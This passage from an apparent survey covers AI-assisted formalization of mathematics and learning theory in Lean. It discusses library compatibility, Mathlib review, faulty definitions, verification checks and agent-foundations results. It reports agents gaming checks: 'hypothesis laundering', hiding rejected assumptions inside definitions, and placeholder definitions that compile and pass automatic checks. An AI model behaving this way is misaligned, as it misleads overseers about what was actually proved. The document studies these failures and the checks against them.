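Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MathlibPR*, call Lean with Mathlib the de facto standard for formal reasoning with language models. Among the provers they name, DeepSeek-Prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover, Seed-Prover and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof all write proofs in Lean. OpenAI used Lean for its mathematical results of October 2026. According to Wang and colleagues, these include a formalization of a reported proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

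Some AI projects cover proof assistants other than Lean. Wu and colleagues cite LISA, a 2021 project on language models for Isabelle proofs; ProofWala, which searches for proofs in both Lean and Rocq; and KELPS, which translates ordinary mathematical language into Lean, Rocq and Isabelle.

Projects usually choose Lean for its library and its users. *AIProver* (2026), a system that formalizes research mathematics, cites Lean's large and active community and Mathlib's stock of definitions and lemmas. Wang and colleagues also expected agents to be better at extending a compiler in Lean. Commercial demand is now another reason. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, reports in a roadmap that customers want tools for AI agents to ship with Lean itself.

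To test their expectation, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6-astra 24 active hours with each version of CompCert to make the compiled programs faster while keeping the correctness theorem. On 29 test programs, running time was 11.7% below the original compiler's with the Lean version and 2.3% below with the Rocq version. The agent completed 106 full builds in Lean and 40 in Rocq. The result is weak evidence about the proof assistants themselves, because each system had only one run and the two starting compilers already differed in speed.

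In the translation tests, statements were harder to translate into Lean and Rocq than into Isabelle and HOL Light, so the tests give no evidence that Lean is an easier language for models. Mathlib, the community and the existing tools explain Lean's lead better than its syntax does. That lead is likely to grow, since every new AI-written proof in Lean is available to the next Lean prover.

### One bound from two packages

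Suppose that a user wants a PAC-Bayes bound that favours simple predictors. Let each bitstring $h$ describe a predictor, and let the prior give it the weight

$$P(h)=\frac{2^{-K(h)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_h 2^{-K(h)}\le 1.$$

If the posterior puts all its weight on one $h$, its divergence from $P$ is $\ln(1/P(h))$, which is at most $K(h)\ln 2$. The basic PAC-Bayes bound then says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ satisfies

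$$L_D(h)\le L_S(h)+\frac{K(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{8n}.$$

For 10,000 examples, $\delta=0.05$ and $\lambda=2{,}400$, the added terms come to 0.060 for a predictor of complexity 100 bits and 0.176 for one of 500 bits.

PAC-Bayes bounds are in FormalSLT and prefix complexity is in Milovanov's package, so a Lean file for this theorem would start with two lines:

```lean
import FormalSLT.PACBayes
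import KolmogorovMathlib
```

A project cannot currently import both FormalSLT, which uses Lean 4.32.2 and the matching Mathlib, and the main branch of *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, which uses Lean 4.35.0. Lean can load a compiled file only if the same version produced it. Lake, its build tool, also allows only one copy of Mathlib per project. Two copies would conflict anyway, because both would define the real numbers under the same name.

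The user therefore has to bring both packages to one version. One option is to move FormalSLT forward to Lean 4.35.0 and repair whatever breaks. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes a collection of outside projects whose upgrades suggest how much might break. When the collection moved to the first release candidate of Lean 4.33, 100 of its 143 projects failed to compile. The move to the first candidate of 4.34 broke only 3 of 148, but the move from there to the final 4.34 broke 97 of 191. A failure may take only one line to fix, and AI agents did most of the repairs. Ilin states that AI wrote all but one page of the paper.

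The other option is to use an older version of the Kolmogorov package. It has branches for earlier Lean releases, but these may lack the newest results, and the user would still have to find one that works with FormalSLT's version of Mathlib. Anyone who also wanted a theorem from *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* would have to update a third package, which uses a release candidate of Lean 4.29.

Once both packages compile together, the user still has to connect their definitions:

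- Hypotheses: the Kolmogorov package measures the complexity of bitstrings, while FormalSLT's bound is about a measurable space of hypotheses. The user has to define which predictor each bitstring describes and prove that its loss is measurable.
- The prior: it has to be a probability measure, so the user needs Kraft's inequality and a proof that $Z$ is positive in order to divide by it.
- Divergence: FormalSLT uses the general, measure-theoretic KL divergence. A lemma has to show that it equals $\ln(1/P(h))$ when the posterior is a single point, with the factor $\ln 2$ to convert bits to nats.
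- Constants: most theorems in the Kolmogorov package hold only up to an additive constant or a logarithmic term, and the figure of 0.060 means something only for a fixed universal machine.

Lean Pool can solve the version problem for the projects it accepts. Its *lean-pool* page listed 406 projects with 14.9 million lines in late November 2026, up from 211 projects in Ilin's paper. But most of the projects are independent, so anyone combining them still has to match their definitions. Tau Ceti, which is written by AI, is meant to be a unified library instead. People decide what it should cover, and it follows Mathlib's design decisions.

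### Mathlib's queue and its policy on AI

Mathlib itself has a single version and a single set of definitions, but additions take time. It had just under 2,000 open pull requests, or proposed changes, in September 2025, according to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*. Many were waiting for their authors or for other changes. According to Xie and colleagues, about 300 were waiting for review, with a median wait of around two weeks. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* set a target of responding within a week in 90% of review rounds by September 2026.

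Individual reviews can take much longer. On 13 May 2026, the Lean community's dashboard, *The mathlib review queue*, listed a 200-line addition on the mean, variance and other properties of the exponential distribution that had been in review for 32 days, and a proposal on directed hypergraphs that had been there for 97 days. Rothgang (2025), in *Scaling mathlib*, counted 28 maintainers. There were still 28 in 2026, although the library had grown a great deal.

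In spring 2026, AI reviewers could not yet save Mathlib's maintainers much work. Xie and colleagues asked models and agents to judge proposed changes that already compiled. The coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, recognized 92% of the versions that Mathlib had accepted but only 12% of those that were later revised or never accepted, so it approved nearly everything. Newer models may do better.

Mathlib allows AI-written contributions if contributors name the tools they used, explain how they used them, understand all the code and can vouch for it. The Lean community warns that, as of March 2026, AI-written code falls far short of Mathlib's standards for generality and maintainability. A contribution from someone who cannot improve the code by hand takes more of the maintainers' effort than it is worth.

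### Should the packages move into Mathlib?

If FormalSLT and the Kolmogorov package were both in Mathlib, the version problem in the example would disappear, and Mathlib's contributors would help maintain them. Ilin finds the current situation worrying because Mathlib lacks much of what research mathematics needs and strict human review keeps its growth linear.

Moving a whole package would take a great deal of review, though. The 20,080 lines of FormalSLT's early version would make about 100 pull requests the size of the exponential-distribution proposal. If these were reviewed one after another, at two weeks each, the transfer would take nearly four years. Many could be reviewed in parallel, but the same few reviewers would have to read them all.

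Scope is another obstacle. The Lean community asks whether mathematics departments teach or study the material and whether it interests the maintainers, who will have to keep it working. It recommends stand-alone repositories for other subjects and for projects that want to move quickly. Much of FormalSLT and the Kolmogorov package might not interest the maintainers, even if mathematics departments teach or study the material.

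In a February 2026 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, one participant argued that AI-written code looks useful and polished whether or not it is, so other projects should use it heavily before Mathlib considers it. Tau Ceti's developers do not submit its code to Mathlib, but Mathlib contributors are free to adopt and rework it.

Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin propose a more radical approach, a library called "merely-true" that accepts any AI-written proof without human review. At each new Lean version, its maintainers would delete every file that no longer compiles and leave it to others to restore them. The blogger thequantummilkman objects in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* that large parts of the library would regularly disappear. Lean Pool's record supports this concern, since the same rule would have removed files from most of its projects in a single upgrade.

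For learning theory, it would be most useful to move shared definitions and their basic lemmas into Mathlib first, because they are short and are what separate packages most need to have in common. Mathlib's adoption of KL divergence is a precedent. Prefix complexity and covering numbers would be good candidates to move next, while the long proofs about them could stay outside.

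## How AI provers depend on existing definitions and lemmas, 2023 to 2026

To prove a Rademacher bound in Lean, an AI prover has to find Hoeffding's lemma in Mathlib, prove McDiarmid's inequality, which Mathlib seems to lack, and write a definition of Rademacher complexity. Search tools help find existing lemmas, and by 2026 agents could often prove missing ones on their own. Writing definitions is riskier, because Lean cannot check whether a definition expresses the intended concept.

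### Finding lemmas that exist

To use a lemma, a prover must write its exact name and prove each of its hypotheses. A language model that relies on memory may get the name wrong or invent a lemma. Retrieval reduces this problem by searching the library for lemmas that look relevant to the current goal and adding their statements to the model's prompt. LeanDojo, released by Kaiyu Yang and co-authors in 2023, was an early retrieval system. Its tests included theorems whose proofs need a lemma that no proof in the training data uses. In 2024 the benchmark miniCTX included theorems from Lean projects outside Mathlib and provided the code that precedes each theorem, so models had to use definitions and lemmas absent from their training data.

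In newer systems, agents run their own searches. *PaperFormalizer* (2026), a tool that formalizes research papers with their authors' help, searches by keyword and uses the search engines Loogle, which finds statements by their form, and LeanSearch, which takes descriptions in ordinary language. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate agent with limited time to check what Mathlib offers for a risky step. This agent reports whether each expected result is available, easy to assemble from existing parts, or missing, so the planning agent can change the plan before other agents start on the proof.

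*MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested what models can do without any search. GPT-5.1 read 109 Mathlib files and proposed small facts that mathematicians use without comment but that seemed to be missing from the library. After filtering, 4,028 statements remained. Each model had one attempt at a proof and up to two repairs. GPT-5.1 with low reasoning effort proved the most, 19.4%, and all the models together proved 37.4%.

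GPT-5.1 often failed because it cited lemmas that do not exist. Goedel-Prover-V2, a smaller model trained on Mathlib, scored higher than GPT-5.1 on basic topics such as real analysis (27.4% against 22.4%) but lower in abstract fields such as category theory (8.2% against 18.6%).

Most of the unsolved statements appear to be provable, since experts who could search Mathlib and use AI assistance proved 107 of a sample of 138. This does not show how much search alone would help, because the experts also used their own skill. All the models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

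### Proving lemmas that are missing

When a library lacks a lemma, a prover has to derive the result instead of citing it, which takes up context and creates more chances for error. Many of these lemmas are small, such as the one stating that two random variables that are equal almost everywhere have the same central moments. Liu and colleagues obtained 1,506 proofs for about 46 cents each in AI model fees, not counting human work. They tidied six of the lemmas by hand and submitted them to Mathlib, which accepted three, including the one on central moments, and rejected one as redundant.

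Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to fill larger gaps with *LeanMarathon*. Three of them had earlier written the 30,000-line learning theory library with Claude Code. Their new system gives a group of GPT-5.5 agents a paper and a list of target theorems. The agents split the proof into lemmas, prove them in parallel and repair statements that turn out to be wrong. In three runs, they proved seven theorems from two recent papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős. The 258 lemmas and theorems cost about 1,070 dollars in tokens.

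One target was a bound on a sum over a set of whole numbers, none of which divides another. The proof uses the fact that the Dirichlet eta function, $1-2^{-s}+3^{-s}-\dots$, increases with $s$. Mathlib had no such lemma, so the agents derived it from a comparison of Gamma distributions, which they also had to prove. The paper covers this argument in one sentence. In another proof, the agents expanded about 62 lines of text into 84 formal pieces, 22 of which work out a step that the text covers with the phrase "an induction gives".

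People chose the targets and had to redesign the system. An earlier version worked on one of the papers for about twelve days without proving any of its four targets. The agent that repaired the proof plan did not have access to the paper, and it invented steps that were not in it. Two rounds of human help came too late. Zhang and colleagues then gave this agent the paper and stopped other agents from abandoning a proof just because it was long. The new version finished in about three days. It also found and repaired a gap in the published proof.

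### Writing definitions that are missing

The same system failed to formalize OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. The disproof uses deep algebraic number theory, and Zhang and colleagues report that almost none of it is in Mathlib. The agents defined a number field as a dummy record and filled in a key step with placeholder values. The file compiled and passed the automatic checks, but the run stalled because the later geometric steps needed properties of actual number fields.

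Wei and colleagues had more success with asymptotic statistics, the theory of how estimators behave in large samples. Mathlib had the measure theory but lacked the field's own concepts, such as the regular estimator, whose error has the same limiting distribution when the true parameter shifts slightly. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote about 80,700 lines of Lean, including roughly 240 definitions and a thousand lemmas and theorems. The main results are five theorems from a textbook by Aad van der Vaart.

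A paper may just call a statistic differentiable, but a Lean user has to choose which definition of the derivative to use. In one of his case studies, Coretto needed the derivative of a statistic as a function of the data's distribution. The Gâteaux derivative covers only changes along fixed straight lines, while the Hadamard derivative also covers directions that vary as they converge. Let $f(a,b)=1$ if $b=a^2$ and $a\neq 0$, and $f(a,b)=0$ otherwise. On every straight line through the origin, $f$ is 0 near the origin, so its Gâteaux derivative there is 0. But at the points $(t,t^2)$ the difference quotient is $1/t$, which grows without bound as $t$ approaches 0, so $f$ has no Hadamard derivative there. The standard argument for the large-sample error of a statistic needs the Hadamard derivative.

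Such a choice may depend on what the author meant, so *PaperFormalizer* pauses for the author to decide. Its developers tried it on their own paper about treatment effects under extreme conditions. The agents made 94 implicit readings explicit and left four further points for the authors to settle. They also found that five of the paper's seven results were false as printed. In a counterexample, the main formula gives an effect of 3/2, but the true effect is 3/4. The authors accepted weaker versions, and the agents proved all seven results in about 26,000 lines of Lean.

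The proofs also used standard results that the base libraries lacked, such as certain Chernoff bounds, from the developers' toolkit of reusable Lean code. They assumed one convergence rate from another paper without proving it. In a second paper, 15 of 29 results needed revision, while all 12 in a third held as printed. These were the developers' own papers, so the trials show little about how well the tool works for other authors.

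### Why a wrong definition is worse than a missing proof

Lean warns about a missing proof, and someone can fill it in later without changing the statement. A wrong definition produces no warning, and correcting it may invalidate every theorem that uses it. In this file, the definition of a bounded loss has the wrong quantifier:

```lean
import Mathlib

structure BoundedLoss (loss : ℕ → ℝ) : Prop where
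  nonneg  : ∀ x, 0 ≤ loss x
  bounded : ∀ b : ℝ, ∀ x, loss x ≤ b

theorem all_losses_equal (loss : ℕ → ℝ) (h : BoundedLoss loss) (x y : ℕ) :
    loss x = loss y := by
  exfalso
  linarith [h.nonneg x, h.bounded (-1) x]
```

The condition `bounded` should start with `∃ b`, because a loss is bounded if some number is an upper bound for it. As written, the condition requires every number, including −1, to be an upper bound, while `nonneg` requires the loss to be at least 0, so no loss meets both conditions. The proof uses `exfalso` to replace the goal with a contradiction, then `linarith` to derive that contradiction from the two inequalities. The same two lines would prove any conclusion about a "bounded" loss. The file contains no `sorry` and no extra axioms.

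Agents that cannot finish a proof may add assumptions to make it easier, which Wei and colleagues call "hypothesis laundering". For a theorem that gives a lower bound on the worst-case risk of any estimator, the agents added four assumptions that the textbook does not make. One required the loss to grow without limit for large errors, which rules out the always-zero loss that the textbook allows. The code still compiled without `sorry`. For another theorem, after an auditing agent rejected two added assumptions, the agents moved them into definitions, so they no longer appeared in the theorem's statement.

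Coretto formalized an error bound for the LASSO, a regression method for data with many variables. His first version was true but nearly empty. It stated only that, for a fixed number $p$ of variables, there is a constant $c$ such that the probability of failure is at most $c/p$, and $c=p$ always works because it gives a bound of 1. He rewrote the theorem so that its assumptions fix the constants in the conclusion.

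Lean's conventions can have a similar effect. Mathlib defines the sum of a divergent series of real numbers as 0, so an early version of the bound on sums over whole numbers was true for any divergent series. An agent noticed this, and the system added the requirement that the series converge.

### Checks and what they can catch

| Check | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling and searching for `sorry` | openly missing proofs | added axioms, wrong statements |
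| `#print axioms` | hidden `sorry`, added axioms | added hypotheses, wrong definitions |
| Comparator | a statement or definition that the prover changed | mistakes in the reviewer's own statement |
| Sanity lemmas | conditions that nothing satisfies, conventions with odd results | mistakes that the chosen examples do not touch |
| Comparison with the source | hypotheses the source does not support | mistakes in the source |
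| Expert reading | any of these, including nearly empty statements | whatever the reader overlooks |

An axiom audit does not show everything a theorem assumes. According to Coretto, the statistics library StatLean declares 44 axioms, most of them standard results without proofs. If a theorem took one of these results as a hypothesis instead, `#print axioms` would not list it, and a reader would have to notice it in the theorem's statement.

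Comparator is useful when a reviewer does not trust whoever supplies the proof. It checks that the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it match those in the reviewer's own file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. An agent that added an assumption to the theorem would fail this check. But if the reviewer's own file contained the faulty `BoundedLoss`, comparator would accept the proof above.

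A sanity lemma would reveal that mistake, because anyone trying to prove that the constant loss 0 is bounded would have to show that 0 is at most −1. One example is rarely enough, so it also helps to prove that an unbounded loss does not satisfy the definition. In a related check, one of seven in their audit, Wei and colleagues have an AI agent judge whether a theorem's assumptions can all be true together. A Lean proof that some object satisfies them all would be stronger evidence.

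In the same audit, every hypothesis must trace to a page of the textbook or to a specific requirement of Lean. If a hypothesis traces to neither, the agents try to remove it, and it can stay only if the user approves it. No unsupported hypothesis remained in the five main theorems. The auditing agent used the same model as the agents it checked, so it may miss the same errors they do.

Expert reading is the most general check, and Yanahama and Sannai's method reduces the work by setting aside anything that matters only to proofs. In the Lean project on Brownian motion, the theorem that the constructed process is a Brownian motion depends on 227 declarations, and an expert has to check 14 of them. These counts do not measure reading time, because a single definition can take much longer to check than a simple lemma.

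### Are library gaps now cheap to fill?

The prices support the view that gaps in the library no longer matter much. The run that proved the missing facts about Gamma distributions and the eta function cost 189 dollars, including the rest of that theorem's proof. Many projects can now afford to fill a gap if Mathlib has the right definitions and lacks only some lemmas.

But these prices leave out human work, much of which now goes into formulating statements. Coretto reports that most of the effort in his five case studies went into choosing settings such as the parameter set, the norm and the order of quantifiers. In the largest run by Zhang and colleagues, the agents classified 32 problem areas. They attributed 26 to the formal version departing from a sound argument in the paper, and 6 to an incomplete argument in the paper.

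There have also been disagreements over the formal statements of prominent results. In September 2026 OpenAI released a Lean formalization with its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion. According to Coretto, Bastounis and co-authors argued that the Lean theorem establishes less than the paper claims. More computing power for proofs would not settle such a dispute, because it is about what the theorem states.

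The evidence therefore suggests that the main task is now to get definitions and statements right. Agents do part of that work. They found most of the misstatements in the Erdős project, and Wei and colleagues had to bring only a minority of discrepancies to the user. People still have to decide what a statement should mean and whether a new definition expresses it. When libraries are separate, people may have to check the same concept again in each one. Coretto found that the recent statistics libraries use six different versions of Lean and that only one of them builds on another.

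## Which learning-theory and agent-foundations results can be formalized today

Two research papers from the second half of 2026, both with Lean proofs, show that results with short, finite definitions can be formalized today. The best-known theorems of agent foundations are harder to formalize because they involve proof lengths, running times or infinite classes of environments.

### A learning rate for many labels

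*Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*, by Li, Han and colleagues, deals with classifiers that choose among many labels instead of two. Let $L^\star$ be the lowest risk in the hypothesis class and $n$ the number of examples. The paper's main result is that the best achievable excess over $L^\star$ is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^\star d_N}{n}}+\frac{d_{DS}}{n}.$$

With $L^\star=0.01$, $n=10{,}000$, $d_N=10$ and $d_{DS}=50$, the two terms are 0.003 and 0.005. The earlier worst-case rate does not depend on $L^\star$, so its first term is 0.032 however low the best hypothesis's error is.

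The Natarajan dimension $d_N$ and the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension $d_{DS}$ both generalize the VC dimension. The Natarajan dimension is the largest number of points that can each be given two labels so that the class realizes every way of choosing one of the two at each point. The DS dimension has a weaker requirement: it is the largest number of points on which the class realizes a pseudo-cube. A pseudo-cube is a finite set of label vectors in which, for every vector and every position, some other vector differs from it only in that position. For example, with the labels 0, 1 and 2, the pairs 00, 01, 11, 12, 22 and 20 form a pseudo-cube on two points. A class that realizes exactly these pairs has DS dimension 2, but its Natarajan dimension is 1 because no choice of two labels per point yields all four combinations.

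Lean has checked the lower bound with one exception. For all $d$ and $D$, the theorem gives a class with Natarajan dimension $d$ or $d+1$ and DS dimension $d+D$. For $L^\star$ between $d/n$ and 1/8, every learner then meets some distribution on which its expected excess risk is at least

$$\frac{1}{12}\sqrt{\frac{L^\star d}{n}}+\frac{1}{15}\min\Bigl(\frac{D}{n},\frac14\Bigr).$$

The exception is a 2022 lemma that provides a pseudo-cube on $D$ points whose class has Natarajan dimension at most 1. The Lean theorem takes such a pseudo-cube as input. Li and colleagues supply one only for $D=2$, a cycle of six label pairs that the kernel verifies by computation. Products of this cycle would cover every even $D$, but their Natarajan dimension may grow to $D/2$. The formal result therefore still depends on the 2022 lemma for classes whose DS dimension is far above their Natarajan dimension.

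The upper bound is less complete. Lean has checked a general theorem about learners that compress their sample to $k$ examples. If such a learner $A$ makes no more errors on the sample than a fixed hypothesis $h$, then with high probability

$$L_D(A(S))\le L_D(h)+12\sqrt{L_D(h)\,\Gamma}+20\,\Gamma,$$

where $\Gamma$ is roughly $(k\ln n+\ln(1/\delta))/n$. The full learner first compresses the class to a finite family, then learns a short menu of labels for each input, and finally chooses within the menu. The Lean theorem assumes the published guarantees for these stages as hypotheses. It also stops before the calculation that turns the error terms into the displayed rate. The paper's statement that Lean has checked its "main theorems" is therefore fully accurate only for the general compression theorem, and for the lower bound once someone supplies the pseudo-cube.

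Mathlib provided the measure theory, including product measures. Li and colleagues had to build a Bernstein inequality, tools for comparing finite distributions, and the theory of the Natarajan and DS dimensions. Mathlib's *Shattering families* file already covers finite families of sets, so their statement that Mathlib has no shattering theory of any kind is too strong. The Natarajan and DS versions of shattering were new.

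Formalizing the lower bound also led to a simpler argument. The printed proof compares distributions through KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality. The Lean proof uses the Hellinger affinity, $\rho(P,Q)=\sum_z\sqrt{P(z)Q(z)}$, which multiplies over independent examples, so that

$$\mathrm{TV}(P^n,Q^n)\le\sqrt{1-\rho(P,Q)^{2n}}.$$

In the earlier example of telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 90% of the time, $\rho^2=0.8$, and this bound gives a minimum of eight tosses, compared with five from Pinsker's inequality. The formal proof needs no logarithms, only the tools for comparing finite distributions that Li and colleagues built themselves.

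### Copying and interleaving

*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, by Matthias Mayer (November 2026), compares two ways to describe a string. One is a zipline program, which builds the string by interleaving shorter strings, taking one symbol from each in turn and stopping at the first missing symbol. For example, interleaving abc, AB and 1234 gives aA1bB2c. The zipline complexity $\mathrm{ZLC}(x)$ is the smallest number of edges in a zipline program for $x$, where a program may reuse a part any number of times.

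An arithmetic repetition system lists some symbols and copies the others from earlier positions. Each copying equation copies symbols from one arithmetic progression of positions to another. The string 010101…, of any length, can be described by two listed symbols and the equation $x[t+2]=x[t]$, so its arithmetic repetition complexity, $\mathrm{ARC}$, is at most 3.

Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction II*, proved that for strings of length $n$

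$$\mathrm{ARC}(x)\le 2\bigl(\sqrt[3]{2n}+1\bigr)\,\mathrm{ZLC}(x)$$

and asked whether the cube root is necessary. Mayer shows that it is not, since $\mathrm{ARC}(x)\le 2n^{1/4}\,\mathrm{ZLC}(x)$. For $n=10^8$, the factor falls from about 1,172 to 200. He also constructs strings for which no exponent below 1/4 works.

The fourth root comes from balancing two terms. A reused part appears in the string along several progressions, and each appearance can copy from another that lies earlier. A progression with a larger step lies earlier only near its start, where $t<\sqrt n$. For example, $4t$ is below $2t+1$ only at $t=0$. The proof handles positions below a threshold $\mu$ one by one and later positions in whole stretches. The overhead per edge is then about $\mu+\sqrt n/\mu$, which is smallest when $\mu$ is about $n^{1/4}$.

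The Lean code covers every numbered definition, statement and proof step of Mayer's own argument, except for some comparisons with other measures that depend on cited results. Mathlib already had two of the results he cites, both bounds by Chebyshev. The code also proves Kosoy's inequality for synchronous programs: ARC is at most the size of the smallest synchronous program. A program is synchronous if all paths from the root to a given part multiply the step by the same number. Where a deduction uses another cited comparison, the Lean theorem assumes that comparison.

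AI agents found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, found the first polynomial gap, with exponent 1/6, and Claude Opus 5.5 found the first lower bound with an exponent approaching 1/4. Codex also audited the whole paper four times. Three of the audits turned up errors, which the agents corrected. Mayer chose the questions, reviewed the proofs and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. Those definitions are about finite strings and graphs, so an outside reader could check them without knowing measure theory or logic.

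### Where Kosoy's question comes from

The question comes from agent foundations, but answering it requires no knowledge of that field. Kosoy calls it "purely combinatorial" and does not mention agent foundations in the paper's main text. She wants efficient predictors with provable limits on their mistakes. In *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026), the first paper of the series, she describes her measures as candidates for tractable analogues of Kolmogorov complexity, with Solomonoff induction as the uncomputable ideal.

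The link is Kosoy's wider research programme. She leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), where Mayer also works. Her funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, describes CORAL's aim as a mathematical theory of agents and lists compositional learning theory, the study of how learners exploit structure built from parts, among its main topics. On her profile page, she writes that her doctoral research and her research at CORAL are "one and the same".

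Mayer's Lean code does not include the prediction theorem that motivated the question of whether ARC is always within a polylogarithmic factor of ZLC. Kosoy's polynomial-time predictor makes $O(\mathrm{ARC}(x)\log n)$ mistakes, so it would also have a good guarantee for zipline programs if ARC were always that close to ZLC. Mayer's lower bound shows that it is not, though another fast predictor might still achieve such a guarantee.

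The mistake bound would be easy to formalize if the predictor didn't have to run in polynomial time. Suppose the predictor knows $n$ and a limit on the complexity, and $N$ strings meet the limit. It predicts the symbol that most of the remaining candidates have next. Every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes. A formal proof of this needs only finite counting. Proving that the predictor runs in polynomial time would require a machine model and a time bound for each of its steps.

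### Cooperation between programs

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász et al., 2014) studies players that are programs and can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise.

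Let $A$ state that one FairBot cooperates with a second, possibly with different code, and let $B$ state that the second cooperates with the first. Then PA proves $A\leftrightarrow\Box B$ and $B\leftrightarrow\Box A$. PA also proves that if $A\wedge B$ is provable, so are $A$ and $B$, so it proves $\Box(A\wedge B)\to(A\wedge B)$. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $A\wedge B$, and both cooperate. If PA is sound, FairBot cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent cooperates.

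This step is short in Lean too. Sentences that PA proves equivalent can stand for one element of a Boolean algebra, where $a\le b$ means that PA proves "if $a$, then $b$", and ⊤ is the provable element:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem fairbots_cooperate {S : Type*} [BooleanAlgebra S]
    (box : S → S)
    (box_inf : ∀ a b, box (a ⊓ b) = box a ⊓ box b)
    (loeb : ∀ a, box a ≤ a → a = ⊤)
    {a b : S} (ha : a = box b) (hb : b = box a) : a ⊓ b = ⊤ := by
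  apply loeb
  rw [box_inf, ← ha, ← hb]
  exact le_inf inf_le_right inf_le_left
```

The file contains no programs and assumes Löb's theorem as `loeb`, which Saitou and Noguchi's package can supply for PA. The modal logic GL can also settle more complicated matches. PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and if PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. Against a program that always cooperates, "PrudentBot cooperates" reduces to $\Box\Box\bot$. This is false because PA is consistent and does not prove the false sentence $\Box\bot$, so PrudentBot defects, whereas FairBot would cooperate.

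Turning these sentences into theorems about code requires connecting programs with formulas. Saitou and Noguchi have a theorem that for every set whose members a program can list, some formula is provable of exactly those members. Proving cooperation requires more, because PA itself must prove $A\leftrightarrow\Box B$. FairBot's "otherwise" is also a problem, because an unlimited search for a proof never stops if there is no proof to find.

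*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies programs that search only through proofs of limited length. Let $p(k)$ state that FairBot with limit $k$ cooperates with a copy of itself. By FairBot's definition, $\Box_k\,p(k)\to p(k)$. Under Critch's version of Löb's theorem, if an implication of this kind is proved for all large $k$ at once, then $p(k)$ holds for all large $k$, as long as the limit on proof length grows fast enough with $k$.

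| Ingredient | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Löb's theorem for PA, GL and its fixed points | in a stand-alone package |
| Programs that refer to their own code | in a central library |
| Formulas for sets that a program can list | in a stand-alone package |
| Derivability conditions with proof lengths | not found |
| Bounded form of Löb's theorem | not found |

Proof length is the obstacle to formalizing the bounded theorem, and it depends partly on how numbers are written. If $k$ is written as $k$ successor symbols in front of a zero, any sentence that mentions $k$ is too long to fit into a proof of $k$ symbols, so the search must fail. A formal development therefore needs short numerals and a way to track proof lengths.

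Another program uses no proofs. With probability $\varepsilon$ it cooperates immediately, and otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Two such programs simulate each other until one cooperates immediately, which takes $1/\varepsilon$ levels on average, and the program at each earlier level then copies that move. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs of this type can also cooperate with proof-based FairBots. Formalizing the case of two copies would require a model of randomized programs but no provability logic.

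### Logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and co-authors introduced logical induction in 2016 as a way to assign probabilities to sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. Each day, a program sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and a share in a sentence pays 1 if it is true. Traders buy and sell shares while a second program gradually lists the theorems of a theory. A trader exploits the market if the worth of its holdings is bounded below but not above across all assignments of truth values consistent with the theorems listed so far. The main theorem is that there is a computable sequence of prices that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can exploit.

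The proof first finds a price at which one trader cannot gain on one day. Suppose the trader buys $\xi(p)$ shares in a single sentence at price $p$, where a negative number means selling. If $\xi$ is continuous, the map that sends $p$ to $p+\xi(p)$, cut off at 0 and 1, has a fixed point. At that price the trader either does not trade, buys at price 1 or sells at price 0, so it cannot gain. For example, if $\xi(p)=0.6-p$, the price is 0.6. The argument fails without continuity, because a trader that buys below 1/2 and sells at 1/2 or above can gain at every price.

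When there are many sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices exist, and a search finds rational prices close enough to them that the possible gains over all days have a finite sum. The proof then limits each trader's possible losses and combines all traders into one, with weights that keep the total loss finite. If any trader could gain without limit, the combined trader could too, but the prices keep its gains bounded.

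Logical induction itself is ungraded because a grade of "Not found" requires a search of forums and repositories, and no such search is on record. The same applies to the entries marked "ungraded" below.

| Ingredient | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Sentences, and theories whose theorems a program can list | in a stand-alone package |
| Partial recursive functions and a universal program | in a central library |
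| Brouwer's fixed-point theorem | at least in another system |
| Definition of polynomial-time computation | in a central library |
| List of all polynomial-time traders | ungraded |
| Trader budgets and the combined trader | ungraded |

The difficult parts are listing the polynomial-time traders and proving that a program can compute the prices from that list. No program can decide whether an arbitrary program runs in polynomial time, so the usual solution is to pair every program with every polynomial time limit and stop it when it reaches that limit. The formalization then needs proofs that the list includes every polynomial-time trader and that every stage of the construction is computable in the chosen model.

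A weaker theorem would avoid most of this work. The market argument applies to any countable family of traders, and the polynomial-time traders are countable because there are countably many programs. In Lean, a user could therefore choose the prices with the axiom of choice and prove that no trader in the family exploits them. This would check the economic part of the proof but would not show that some program can compute the prices.

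### Optimality for AIXI

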